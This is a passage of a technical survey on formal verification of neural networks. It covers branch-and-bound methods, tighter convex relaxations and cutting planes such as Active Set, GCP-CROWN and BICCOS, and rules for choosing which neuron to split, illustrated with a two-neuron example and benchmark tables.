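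Beta-CROWN may still make more progress in a few steps, plausibly because its multipliers stay consistent across layers and it has free variables only for splits and for unstable neurons that use their lower line. The decomposition has to adjust a multiplier for every hidden neuron. However, the loss of concavity works against beta-CROWN.

The running times are consistent with some advantage for bound propagation. On the same machine and with BaBSR's splitting rule, α-CROWN and the decomposition took similar times on the base CIFAR-10 network. On the deep network, α-CROWN was almost three times as fast, even though its bounds did not use the split constraints.

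With the newer splitting rule from Oxford, beta-CROWN took less than half of BaDNB's average time on the base network, even though it explored over five times as many subproblems, because it processed each one faster. On the deep network, it explored about a ninth as many subproblems as BaDNB. BaDNB's times came from its own paper because its code was not yet public, so differences in hardware and implementation may explain part of the gap in times.

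## Tighter relaxations and cutting planes solved in the dual

With fixed intermediate bounds, the 2018 and 2020 duals and beta-CROWN cannot give a bound higher than the optimum of the triangle relaxation, which treats each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the two-neuron example, the limit is −0.15.

A verifier can get past the barrier without branching by adding linear inequalities that hold for every real run of the network but exclude some impossible runs that the triangles allow. In integer programming, such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. Each cut has its own nonnegative multiplier and adds computation to each step, and there are usually far too many possible cuts to include them all.

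### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation treats a neuron's input z as a single number and ignores the earlier outputs that produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) instead relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it.

Their formulation gives each ReLU a state variable p, which is 1 when the ReLU passes its input on and 0 when it outputs zero. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, two inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

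- h ≤ u·p
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − p)

If p may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints reduce to the triangle. Now suppose that z = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ + b, where each yᵢ has its own range. Let lowᵢ be the end of that range that makes wᵢ·yᵢ smallest, and highᵢ the end that makes it largest. Anderson and colleagues add one inequality for every subset I of the neuron's inputs:

h ≤ Σ wᵢ·(yᵢ − lowᵢ·(1 − p)) + Σ wᵢ·highᵢ·p + b·p

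The first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. If l and u come from interval arithmetic, the empty subset gives h ≤ u·p and the full subset gives h ≤ z − l·(1 − p). A neuron with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to list. But one pass over the weights finds the inequality that a given point violates most, by putting each input in whichever sum makes its term smaller. An LP solver can therefore start with the ordinary constraints, add the most violated inequality and solve again.

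Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, proved that this is the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron over a box of inputs. The triangle can overestimate the neuron's output by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. They also built a bound propagation method that takes its linear upper bounds from the new inequalities, and it verified more images than solving the triangle LP exactly did.

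In the example, eliminating p leaves two upper limits on h1:

- h1 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 1.5
- h1 ≤ 0.5·x1 + x2 + 1.5

The triangle's upper edge is the average of these two. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the triangle allows h1 to be as large as 2, while the new limits allow only the true value of 1. The bound on f stays at −0.15 because f is lowered by making h1 small, which upper limits on h1 don't prevent, and because h2 has only one input, so its relaxation is still the triangle.

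An inequality that links the two neurons does help. When x1 is positive, h2 = x1 and h1 is at least 2·x1 − 1, so h2 is at most 0.5·h1 + 0.5. When x1 is zero or negative, h2 is 0. The cut h2 ≤ h1 + 0.5 therefore always holds, and it gives f = 0.6 + h1 − h2 ≥ 0.1 without branching. This cut is unusually strong because it amounts to the property being verified. In a large network, a single cut normally closes only part of the gap.

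### The Oxford solvers: Active Set and Saddle Point

De Palma, Behl and three colleagues, all five at Oxford, applied multiplier methods to Anderson and colleagues' relaxation in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021). The article extends a conference paper from the same year.

The earlier duals could not be reused directly for the tighter relaxation. In Lagrangian decomposition, each group would become an LP with exponentially many constraints, so comparing three corners per neuron would no longer be enough. The 2018 dual gives the triangle relaxation again, and a modified version of it would require solving an LP at every step.

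They therefore moved every constraint except the variables' ranges into the objective. For fixed multipliers, the optimum puts each h at one end of its range and each p at 0 or 1, so computing the bound is easy again. The remaining problem is the number of multipliers, because there is one for every subset inequality.

Active Set keeps multipliers only for inequalities that seem useful:

1. Start with the ordinary constraints and improve their multipliers with Adam.
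2. At the current minimising values, find each neuron's most violated inequality and add a multiplier for it, starting at zero.
3. Continue improving all the multipliers, resetting any negative ones to zero.
4. After a fixed number of steps, go back to step 2.

The slope of the bound with respect to a multiplier equals the violation of its constraint, so step 2 adds the multipliers that would initially improve the bound fastest. Without step 2, the method is a new solver for the triangle relaxation, which De Palma and colleagues call Big-M. This solver performed about as well as the proximal solver from 2020.

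Active Set needs more memory with every inequality it adds. The second solver, Saddle Point, covers all the inequalities at once. It can do this because the multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums per layer, whose size is proportional to the number of neurons. The solver caps the total of each neuron's multipliers and takes Frank–Wolfe steps towards corners of the permitted region. At a corner, at most one of a neuron's subset multipliers is non-zero, so each update adds only one new term per neuron to the sums. The same pass over the weights finds that term. The cap excludes the best multipliers if it is set too low.

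Both solvers take longer per step than the earlier ones. A subset inequality uses only some of a neuron's weights, and in a convolutional layer the subset can change from one image position to the next. Standard convolution routines can't vary the weights by position, so the team wrote their own.

They tested the bounds on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with input changes of up to 5/255. After 600 steps, Active Set gave better bounds on average than Gurobi with one added inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Saddle Point gave weaker bounds than Active Set in short runs but caught up in longer ones.

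### Stratified bounding

Computing tight bounds wastes time on subproblems that a loose bound could settle after a few more splits. De Palma and colleagues therefore use a loose method by default and switch to a tight one only where they expect it to save time. They call this stratified bounding.

The rule estimates the size of the remaining search. If a subproblem's bound is L < 0 and each split raises the bound by g on average, the search needs about 2^(−L/g + 1) − 1 subproblems. The verifier first measures how much higher the tight bound is on the original problem, then makes this estimate for both methods. It switches to the tight method if doing so reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the computation for each.

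For example, suppose L = −1, g = 0.1 and the tight bound is 0.2 higher. The estimates are 2,047 subproblems without the tight method and 511 with it, so the tight method is worthwhile if it takes less than about four times as long per subproblem. If so, the verifier uses it for that subproblem and all its descendants.

The team compared the methods inside BaBSR on the three CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier Oxford tests, with 100 properties each. The table gives the average time and number of subproblems.

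| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal solver | 884 s, 82,699 | 568 s, 43,752 | 281 s, 10,763 |
| Big-M | 827 s, 68,582 | 534 s, 35,877 | 253 s, 9,347 |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s, 9,472 | 170 s, 1,873 | 227 s, 2,302 |
| Stratified, Active Set with 100 steps | 415 s, 10,449 | 163 s, 2,402 | 200 s, 2,710 |
| Stratified, Active Set with 600 steps | 360 s, 4,806 | 181 s, 1,404 | 148 s, 1,062 |
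| Stratified, Active Set with 1,650 steps | 463 s, 7,485 | 286 s, 1,635 | 251 s, 1,119 |
| Stratified, Saddle Point with 1,000 steps | 382 s, 5,673 | 417 s, 1,901 | 541 s, 2,552 |

With the same splitting rule and graphics processor, a modest number of Active Set steps clearly helped. On the base network, they halved the time compared with Big-M and reduced timeouts from 19% to 7%. Tightening the bounds further by increasing the steps from 100 to 600 helped on two networks and hurt on the third, while 1,650 steps were slower than 600 on all three.

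### Does the extra cost cancel the gain?

The main argument against tighter relaxations is that beta-CROWN did well with the triangle relaxation. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists its results on the same benchmark. On the base network, beta-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and 208,018 subproblems, or about 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem. Active Set with 100 steps needed 22 times fewer subproblems, but each one took about 45 milliseconds, nearly 80 times as long.

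This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation, because beta-CROWN ran with a newer splitting rule and on different hardware. On the deep network, beta-CROWN needed 41 subproblems and Active Set needed 2,302, a difference that beta-CROWN's looser relaxation can't explain. BaDNB also combined the triangle relaxation with the newer splitting rule, and its average times were better than or close to those of every version of Active Set in the table. So in 2021, a better splitting rule often helped more than a tighter relaxation. Later verifiers combined tighter relaxations with fast bound propagation.

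### MN-BaB: multipliers for groups of neurons

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich. MN-BaB adds cuts from PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints to a backward pass like beta-CROWN's.

Suppose the backward pass has reached a layer with a lower bound that is linear in the outputs h, and that a cut has the form P·h + Q·z ≤ r. The pass then takes three steps:

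1. Add γ·(P·h + Q·z − r) to the bound, where the multiplier γ is at least 0.
2. Replace each h with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of its new coefficient.
3. Add the β terms for any splits.

The first step is valid because the bracket is never positive on a genuine run. In the example, the cut h2 − h1 ≤ 0.5 changes the expression to

0.6 + (1 − γ)·h1 − (1 − γ)·h2 − 0.5·γ.

With the best slopes, the bound is −0.15 + 0.25·γ for γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 both neurons drop out and the bound reaches 0.1. Larger values weaken the bound, which falls to −2.4 at γ = 2. MN-BaB finds γ, α and β together by gradient ascent.

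Ferrari and colleagues tested the cuts on two CIFAR-10 residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. They used 100 images and changes of up to 1/255.

| Method | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| No branching, no cuts | 30% (0.4 s) | 58% (0.7 s) |
| No branching, with cuts | 39% (13.2 s) | 61% (4.1 s) |
| BaBSR, no cuts | 42% (247 s) | 61% (78 s) |
| BaBSR, with cuts | 47% (213 s) | 63% (66 s) |

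The cuts reduced the number of subproblems needed for the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The average time fell by only 14% to 16%, partly because each bound takes longer to compute and partly because timeouts dominate the averages. The benefit was larger on ResNet6-A, which was trained with weaker regularisation and is harder to verify.

With its own splitting rules added, MN-BaB verified 55% of images on ResNet6-A and 67% on ResNet6-B, compared with 52% and 67% for beta-CROWN. On a third, deeper network, MN-BaB verified 23% and beta-CROWN 18%. Ferrari and colleagues describe this difference of five images as a gain of up to 28%, which is a relative figure.

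On the CIFAR-10 network ConvBig, MN-BaB has no lead over beta-CROWN. MN-BaB reached 51.5% against an earlier 50.3% for beta-CROWN, but Wang and colleagues later reported 51.6% for beta-CROWN. The evidence for MN-BaB is strongest on networks with many unstable neurons, where a single split achieves little.

### GCP-CROWN: cuts from an integer programming solver

PRIMA's cuts involve neurons in one layer. General integer programming solvers can find cuts that connect several layers, and many of these use the state variables p, which don't appear in beta-CROWN's backward pass. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver could sometimes prove a hard property quickly, even without branching, when the best specialised verifiers timed out. They attributed this to the solver's cuts.

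GCP-CROWN accepts any linear cut on the variables z, h and p from any layers. The dual of the LP relaxation with these cuts leads to a modified backward pass, in which each cut has one multiplier. A cut's terms in h change the coefficients before the ReLUs are relaxed, its terms in z change them afterwards, and its terms in p can change the slope of a neuron's linear upper bound. Without cuts, the method is beta-CROWN.

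The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial solver that, unlike Gurobi, can export its cuts. Zhang and colleagues switched off CPLEX's branching and ran the solver on the CPU while the GPU carried out branch and bound. Whenever CPLEX finds new cuts for the original problem, the verifier adds them to all open subproblems; otherwise, the search continues as before. When there are too many subproblems for one batch, the verifier begins with the easiest, so that stronger cuts are ready by the time it reaches the hard ones.

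GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties on the three Oxford networks, with average times of 4.1, 3.0 and 3.9 seconds, compared with 118, 78 and 5.7 seconds for beta-CROWN. On the base network, the average number of subproblems fell from 208,018 to 2,581. Both methods used the same code and splitting rule, so this comparison is much better evidence that tighter relaxations help than the earlier one with Active Set.

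The harder benchmark, oval21, has 30 properties, of which at most 27 can be true because attacks refuted the others. GCP-CROWN verified 23 according to the paper's table and 22 according to its text. The best tools in the 2021 competition each verified 11. An integer programming solver with tight intermediate bounds verified 15 by itself, so neither the cuts nor the fast search fully explains the result.

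### BICCOS: cuts from subproblems already proved

CPLEX finds few useful cuts for large networks before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) instead get cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself, using a method called BICCOS that they present in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*.

When the verifier proves a subproblem, it learns that no counterexample has that combination of ReLU states. Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of this information. BICCOS turns it into a cut. If S₊ is the set of neurons that the subproblem split to z ≥ 0 and S₋ the set that it split to z < 0, the cut is

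(sum of p over S₊) − (sum of p over S₋) ≤ (number of neurons in S₊) − 1.

In this form, the cut is useless in the same search tree, because every other branch already differs from the proved one in at least one split and so satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping splits that have a zero multiplier and did little to raise the bound. It then checks whether the subproblem can still be proved with the remaining splits. If so, it keeps the shorter cut and tries to shorten it further.

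The two-neuron example shows why this matters. Suppose the verifier splits z1 first and then splits z2 in the half with z1 < 0.

1. The leaf where both inputs are negative has a bound of 0.6, which gives the cut p1 + p2 ≥ 1.
2. In the half with z1 ≥ 0, p1 is already 1, so this cut has no effect.
3. The condition z2 < 0 also gives a bound of 0.6 by itself. BICCOS can therefore drop z1 and shorten the cut to p2 ≥ 1.
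4. In the half with z1 ≥ 0, the new cut forces h2 = z2. The bound rises from −0.15 to 0.1, and this half needs no second split.

Unlike the earlier cuts, this one excludes some genuine runs, namely all those with z2 < 0. That is safe because the verifier has already proved that f is positive for them. A bound computed with such a cut could exceed the true minimum f*, but the cut can't exclude a counterexample.

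Shorter cuts rule out more, so BICCOS searches breadth-first to prove subproblems with few splits early. Before the main search, it also briefly grows several trees with different splits. A cut from one tree applies to all of them. BICCOS then keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

Zhou and colleagues reran all three methods on the networks from the SDP-FO paper, using 200 images per network and a limit of 200 seconds. The table gives the percentage verified and the average time.

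| Network | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 (3.5 s) | 70.5 (7.3 s) | 75.5 (13.4 s) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 (5.2 s) | 48.5 (4.8 s) | 49.0 (4.3 s) | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 (0.8 s) | 48.0 (1.5 s) | 48.5 (1.8 s) | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 (4.8 s) | 47.5 (9.7 s) | 48.5 (10.3 s) | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 (0.8 s) | 54.5 (3.8 s) | 56.0 (5.2 s) | 57.5 |
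| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 (6.4 s) | 49.0 (10.1 s) | 54.5 (17.8 s) | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 (3.2 s) | 58.5 (8.3 s) | 62.0 (9.6 s) | 63.5 |

On four of the networks, BICCOS beat GCP-CROWN by at most 1.5 percentage points (three images). Its lead was larger on the MNIST network and the two CNN-B networks. The average times rose partly because it solved harder cases. On smaller networks, BICCOS can use the solver's cuts alongside its own.

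The difference between the two sources of cuts is clearer on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. On two competition benchmarks from 2024, beta-CROWN verified 119 and 135 properties. It verified 119 and 134 with the solver's cuts, while BICCOS verified 125 and 140.

### What these papers credit to Oxford and DeepMind

Active Set gave a multiplier to each selected cut a year before MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN did. Both later papers cite it only as related work. Ferrari and colleagues call it the closest method to their own MN-BaB and point out that each of its constraints covers only one neuron's output. They credit beta-CROWN and DeepPoly, an earlier bound propagation method from ETH, for their own bounds.

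Zhang and colleagues say that Wong and Kolter, Salman and colleagues, and beta-CROWN inspired their derivation. They cite Lagrangian decomposition as one of the methods that replaced slow LP solvers, and note that it could handle their cuts too. GCP-CROWN's dual therefore descends mainly from Wong and Kolter's work.

Oxford's direct influence is in the rest of the verifier. Ferrari and colleagues credit Bunel and colleagues with the branch-and-bound framework. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS both use the Oxford group's splitting rule, FSB, and were tested on Oxford's benchmarks and the networks from DeepMind's SDP-FO paper.

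### Tighter sets in place of extra cuts

ZonoDual, the zonotope version of Lagrangian decomposition by Jordan and colleagues, gives a bound at least as tight as the decomposition's for any given ρ. Its relative speed depends on the task. To bound only the output of a deep MNIST network, the version that pairs neurons took 10.9 seconds, against 4.8 for the triangle LP, 2.5 for the proximal solver and 16.9 for Active Set. When the methods also bounded every hidden neuron, ZonoDual took 52 seconds, including the time to compute its starting bounds with the proximal solver. The LP took 2,132 seconds, and Active Set took 289 seconds to produce similar or worse bounds.

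On the MNIST network ConvSmall, ZonoDual verified 52.6% of images without branching, while the proximal solver verified 16.6%. Beta-CROWN verified 72.7% with branching, in less time than ZonoDual. Jordan and colleagues say it is unclear whether ZonoDual could outperform beta-CROWN inside branch and bound, where a verifier may have to bound millions of subproblems.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links neurons through their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. It uses semidefinite programming to derive a linear bound that fits into an ordinary backward pass and adds only one parameter per layer. For n neurons, this bound can be up to √n times tighter than bounding each neuron separately. The corners of a box are likewise √n times as far from its centre as the surface of the largest ball inside it. Added to α-CROWN, the method came close to the tightness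 of full semidefinite programming on networks with up to 65,000 neurons, while full semidefinite methods can handle only small models.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the input set and tighten the intermediate bounds during branch and bound, just as the split z1 < 0 tightened the limit on z2 in the two-neuron example. Its clipping algorithms provide some of the benefit of recomputing every neuron's limits with less computation.

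Like stratified bounding, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) addresses where to use the extra computation. It computes multi-neuron bounds for only some neurons and uses these bounds to tighten their limits instead of branching on those neurons.

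## Choosing which neuron to split

In the two-neuron example, splitting in the wrong order more than doubles the work. Splitting z2 first proves the property with three bounding problems, counting the original one. If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, splitting z1 first leaves the bound at −0.15 in both halves, so the verifier has to split z2 in each half and solve seven problems in total. The split on z1 only doubles the remaining work. Ten levels of such splits at the top of a large tree would multiply the work by about a thousand.

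One remedy is strong branching, a rule from integer programming that tries every split before choosing. For each unstable ReLU, the verifier bounds both halves of the split, then picks the neuron that raises the bounds most. This produces small search trees but takes too long on large networks. The base CIFAR-10 network has 3,172 ReLUs, so a single decision could require more than 6,000 bounds. The Oxford group developed three faster approximations.

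### BaBSR's score

BaBSR, the method that Bunel and colleagues built for larger networks, estimates the effect of every possible split with one backward pass. The estimate comes from Wong and Kolter's dual bound. Let g be the number that their pass carries back to a neuron's output h, and let b be the neuron's bias, the constant term in z. Write a = u/(u − l) for the slope of the triangle's upper edge and d = −u·l/(u − l) for its height at z = 0. With the lower line's slope also set to a, an unstable neuron directly contributes

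−a·g·b − d·max(g, 0)

to the bound. A split changes this contribution in one of two ways:

- For z < 0, the pass replaces g with 0 and the contribution becomes 0, a gain of a·g·b + d·max(g, 0).
- For z ≥ 0, the pass keeps g and the contribution becomes −g·b, a gain of (a − 1)·g·b + d·max(g, 0).

The score is the absolute value of the smaller gain, and BaBSR splits the neuron with the highest score. In the example, both biases are 0, and g is −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The first neuron scores 0. The second has d = 0.5 and scores 0.5, so BaBSR correctly splits the second neuron.

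The score is a rough estimate because it ignores how a split changes the numbers that the backward pass sends to earlier layers. Including those changes would take up to two backward passes per neuron. Bunel and colleagues found that the two terms they kept usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes.

If all the scores are close to zero, they are a poor guide to which neuron to split. The original method then uses other rules, such as a random choice that favours layers whose weight matrices are not mostly zeros. The version De Palma and colleagues describe uses a backup score, d·max(g, 0), which is the largest gap between the ReLU and the triangle's upper edge, multiplied by that edge's dual variable.

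### Graph neural networks that imitate strong branching

In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) replaced the fixed formula with a graph neural network (GNN) trained to make the same choices as strong branching.

The graph is the network being verified, with a node for each input, hidden neuron and output, and the weights as edge labels. A hidden neuron's features include its limits l and u, its bias and its values in the LP's primal and dual solutions. The GNN computes a vector for each node by going forward and then backward through the layers several times. A small network turns each vector into a score, and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. Because all the layers share the same update functions, a GNN trained on one network can also run on a larger one.

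The training target is the relative improvement from a split. If the subproblem has a bound L below 0 and its two halves have bounds L1 and L2, the improvement is

m = (min(L1, 0) + min(L2, 0) − 2·L) / (−2·L).

This is 1 if the split proves both halves and 0 if it raises neither bound. In the example, z2 gets 1 and z1 gets 0. In a large network, many splits are about equally good, so Lu and Kumar sorted the candidates into a few classes by m. The GNN only had to rank neurons from better classes above neurons from worse ones.

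Producing these targets requires strong branching, which is slow. Lu and Kumar used it throughout the search on only a quarter of the properties that BaBSR had solved in time. On the rest, they made up to ten splits with a fast rule before using strong branching to produce a training example, so that the data covered different depths of the search. With strong branching, they tested only the neurons that BaBSR ranked highly and a random sample of at least 5% of each layer.

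If the GNN makes a poor choice, it is likely to repeat it in both subproblems, since their features resemble the parent's. The verifier therefore checks m after each choice and switches to a fast heuristic if m is too low. Optionally, the GNN can also learn from these failures during the search.

The table gives the average time and number of branches when Gurobi computes the LP bounds. Lu and Kumar trained the GNN on the base network only.

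| Properties | BaBSR | GNN | GNN with online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 545 s, 579 | 273 s, 286 | 209 s, 253 |
| Base, medium | 1,370 s, 1,405 | 592 s, 583 | 556 s, 502 |
| Base, hard | 3,128 s, 2,494 | 1,577 s, 995 | 1,369 s, 814 |
| Wide | 4,137 s, 843 | 2,368 s, 387 | 2,179 s, 354 |
| Deep | 4,016 s, 417 | 2,309 s, 209 | 2,220 s, 199 |

The GNN roughly halved both the time and the number of branches, including on the two networks it had not seen in training. The comparison probably favours the GNN somewhat, because Lu and Kumar selected the properties and graded their difficulty by how long BaBSR took. A property on which BaBSR happened to choose badly was therefore more likely to count as hard.

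Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, added a second GNN for bounding. It outputs directions for updating the multipliers ρ of the Lagrangian decomposition, replacing the slower supergradient steps. Each GNN alone saved time, and together they halved the time and the number of branches compared with several leading verifiers.

### Filtered smart branching

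Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no training. It uses BaBSR-style scores to draw up a shortlist and then applies strong branching, with fast bounds, to that list alone:

1. Run one backward pass and compute a modified BaBSR score and the backup score for every unstable ReLU.
2. From each layer, take the neuron with the highest modified score and the one with the highest backup score.
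3. For each candidate, bound both halves with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's method, and keep the better bound for each half.
4. Give each candidate the lower of its two bounds, and split the candidate for which this number is highest.

Step 4 uses the worse half because the verifier has to prove both halves. The deep network has five hidden layers, so FSB tests at most ten of its 6,756 ReLUs. These tests take negligible time compared with the iterative solver that computes the final bounds.

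In the example, both scores select z2, so the shortlist has only one neuron. If FSB also tested z1, the worse half of that split would have a bound of −2.4, compared with −0.9 for z2. Both bounds are far too loose to prove the property, but they rank the two splits correctly.

De Palma and colleagues say they modified the BaBSR score to favour splits that help both halves, but their printed formula does the opposite. For a neuron with l = −1, u = 1, g = 1 and b = 0.4, the estimated gains are 0.7 for z < 0 and 0.3 for z ≥ 0. BaBSR's score is the smaller gain, 0.3, while the modified score is the larger, 0.7. The preference for balanced splits therefore comes from step 4 of FSB, not the new score.

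They compared the rules using the proximal solver and the same method for intermediate bounds throughout. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out after an hour.

| Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 823 s, 146,700, 20% | 524 s, 67,496, 11% | 234 s, 15,443, 4% |
| Modified score | 704 s, 125,989, 17% | 300 s, 38,477, 6% | 256 s, 13,573, 4% |
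| GNN | 634 s, 92,904, 14% | 275 s, 25,337, 6% | 88 s, 3,959, 1% |
| FSB | 546 s, 85,434, 12% | 247 s, 20,324, 6% | 32 s, 1,702, 0% |

The modified score reduced the number of subproblems on all three networks. On the deep network, verification was still slower than with BaBSR's score, because the splits tended to be in early layers, which required recomputing more intermediate bounds. Testing the shortlist then cut the time by about a fifth on the base and wide networks and by 87% on the deep one.

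De Palma and colleagues retrained the GNN for their solver but left out online learning, which had saved 6% to 23% of the time on the base network in Lu and Kumar's tests. A similar saving could close much of the gap to FSB on the base and wide networks, but not on the deep one. FSB would still have the advantage of needing no training data.

FSB became the splitting rule of BaDNB. De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on a network with 16,643 ReLUs, where it averaged 211 seconds and timed out on 4.9% of properties. BaBSR with the same solver averaged 842 seconds and timed out on 22%.

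### Separating the rule from the bound

Wang and colleagues tested beta-CROWN with both BaBSR's rule and FSB and listed the results next to those of earlier verifiers. The table below arranges some of these results by bounding method and splitting rule. Each network has 100 properties.

| Bounds | Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | BaBSR | 2,368 s, 1,021, 36% | 2,871 s, 813, 49% | 2,751 s, 401, 39% |
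| LP solver | GNN, online | 1,795 s, 565, 33% | 1,367 s, 373, 15% | 1,055 s, 132, 4% |
| Decomposition | BaBSR | 808 s, 195,480, 20% | 506 s, 74,203, 10% | 266 s, 12,723, 4% |
| Decomposition | GNN | 662 s, 67,938, 16% | 280 s, 17,896, 6% | 95 s, 1,990, 1% |
| Decomposition (BaDNB) | FSB | 309 s, 38,239, 7% | 166 s, 11,214, 4% | 10.5 s, 368, 0% |
| Beta-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s, 509,609, 6% | 118 s, 217,691, 3% | 6.1 s, 205, 0% |
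| Beta-CROWN | FSB | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |

These times come from different machines, and each method's developers reported most of its figures, so small differences between bounding methods mean little. The results for the decomposition with a GNN come from the report on the 2020 competition.

The two beta-CROWN rows give the fairest comparison of splitting rules, since Wang and colleagues ran both. FSB reduced the number of subproblems by factors of 2.4, 1.9 and 5 on the three networks. On the base network it also cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds, but that average depends almost entirely on timeouts. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the whole difference comes from FSB settling three more of the 100 properties within the hour. On the wide network, settling one more property accounts for 36 of the 40 seconds saved.

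The improvement is larger with the decomposition, where BaDNB reduces the average time on the base network from 808 to 309 seconds, but only a little over half of it comes from FSB. BaDNB also computes intermediate bounds differently and adjusts the number of solver iterations. When De Palma and colleagues changed only the branching rule, the time fell from 823 to 546 seconds.

Comparing beta-CROWN and the decomposition under the same branching rule shows the effect of their bounds. On the base network, beta-CROWN was 3.6 times faster with BaBSR's rule and 2.6 times faster with FSB. The two methods also computed intermediate bounds differently, which probably explains much of the result on the deep network, where beta-CROWN with BaBSR's rule needed 205 subproblems and the decomposition needed 12,723. Computing the final bound faster could not by itself shrink the tree that much.

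On that network, either improvement alone gave most of the speedup. BaDNB cut the time from 266 seconds to 10.5, and beta-CROWN with the old rule cut it to 6.1. Combining beta-CROWN with FSB saved only another 0.4 seconds, probably because fixed overhead dominates when the search has just 41 subproblems. On the harder base network, the best result required both improvements.

### Looking two splits ahead

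*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that FSB is still the standard rule in α,β-CROWN. It describes FSB as a lookahead of depth one, because FSB simulates one split for each candidate. A split can also make the next one more effective, but simulating a single split cannot detect this benefit.

Their method looks two splits ahead during the first five rounds of the search, where a bad choice does the most damage, and then switches to FSB. It shortlists 15 neurons by BaBSR score and simulates a split on each. In both halves, it simulates a second split and scores the results. If S₀ is the score of the first split and S₊ and S₋ are the scores from the two halves, the total is

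S₀ + 0.5·S₊·S₋/(S₊ + S₋ + 1).

The fraction rewards balance. Scores of 5 and 5 give about 2.3, while 9 and 1 give about 0.8.

In α,β-CROWN, looking ahead gave modest gains over a rule from 2021 on six image benchmarks. It reduced the average time on solved properties by 4% to 22%, and it solved one more property on each of two benchmarks and the same number on the other four.

Davis and colleagues also added lookahead to Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. On a benchmark of 235 properties defined by patterns of neuron activity, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47. The simulated splits can also show that a neuron has the same sign in both halves of a split on another neuron. The first neuron is then stable in the whole subproblem, so Marabou never has to split it there.

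### Splitting activations other than ReLU

For a ReLU, the verifier only has to choose the neuron, because 0 is the natural place to split, but for a sine or a sigmoid it also has to choose where to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses both choices with GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

GenBaB splits at the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For a sine between −2 and 3, the midpoint is 0.5, but the best point is about 1.52, near the top of the curve. Before verification starts, the program computes these points for a grid of possible limits and stores them in a table for the search to use.

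To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the bound on each side of a possible split. It recomputes the lines that bound the functions directly after the neuron, then skips the rest of the backward pass by using linear bounds, saved at the start, that express each neuron in terms of the network's input. BaBSR's score also avoids a full pass for each neuron, but by ignoring the effect on earlier layers. After splitting a neuron, GenBaB enforces the split condition with a multiplier, as beta-CROWN does.

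The same method covers operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in Transformers. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, it raised the share of verified properties from 4% to 60%. However, the completeness argument for ReLU networks doesn't apply here, because a piece of a sine curve is still curved, so no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact.

### Choosing the next subproblem

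A verifier must also choose which open subproblem to work on next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, by Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), presents Oliva, which starts with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates this likelihood from the lower bound and the number of splits so far. A very negative bound suggests a violation, and more splits tighten the relaxation, which makes a negative bound less likely to be a false alarm.

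One version of Oliva always explores the most promising subproblem. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts unpromising choices often at first and less often as the search continues. The second version is therefore less likely to get stuck in a part of the tree that only looked promising.

In the paper's small example, two subproblems have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva splits the one at −2 first, finds a counterexample in one of the halves and solves two fewer bounding problems than a first-come, first-served search. In tests on 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than the verifiers it was compared with on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10.

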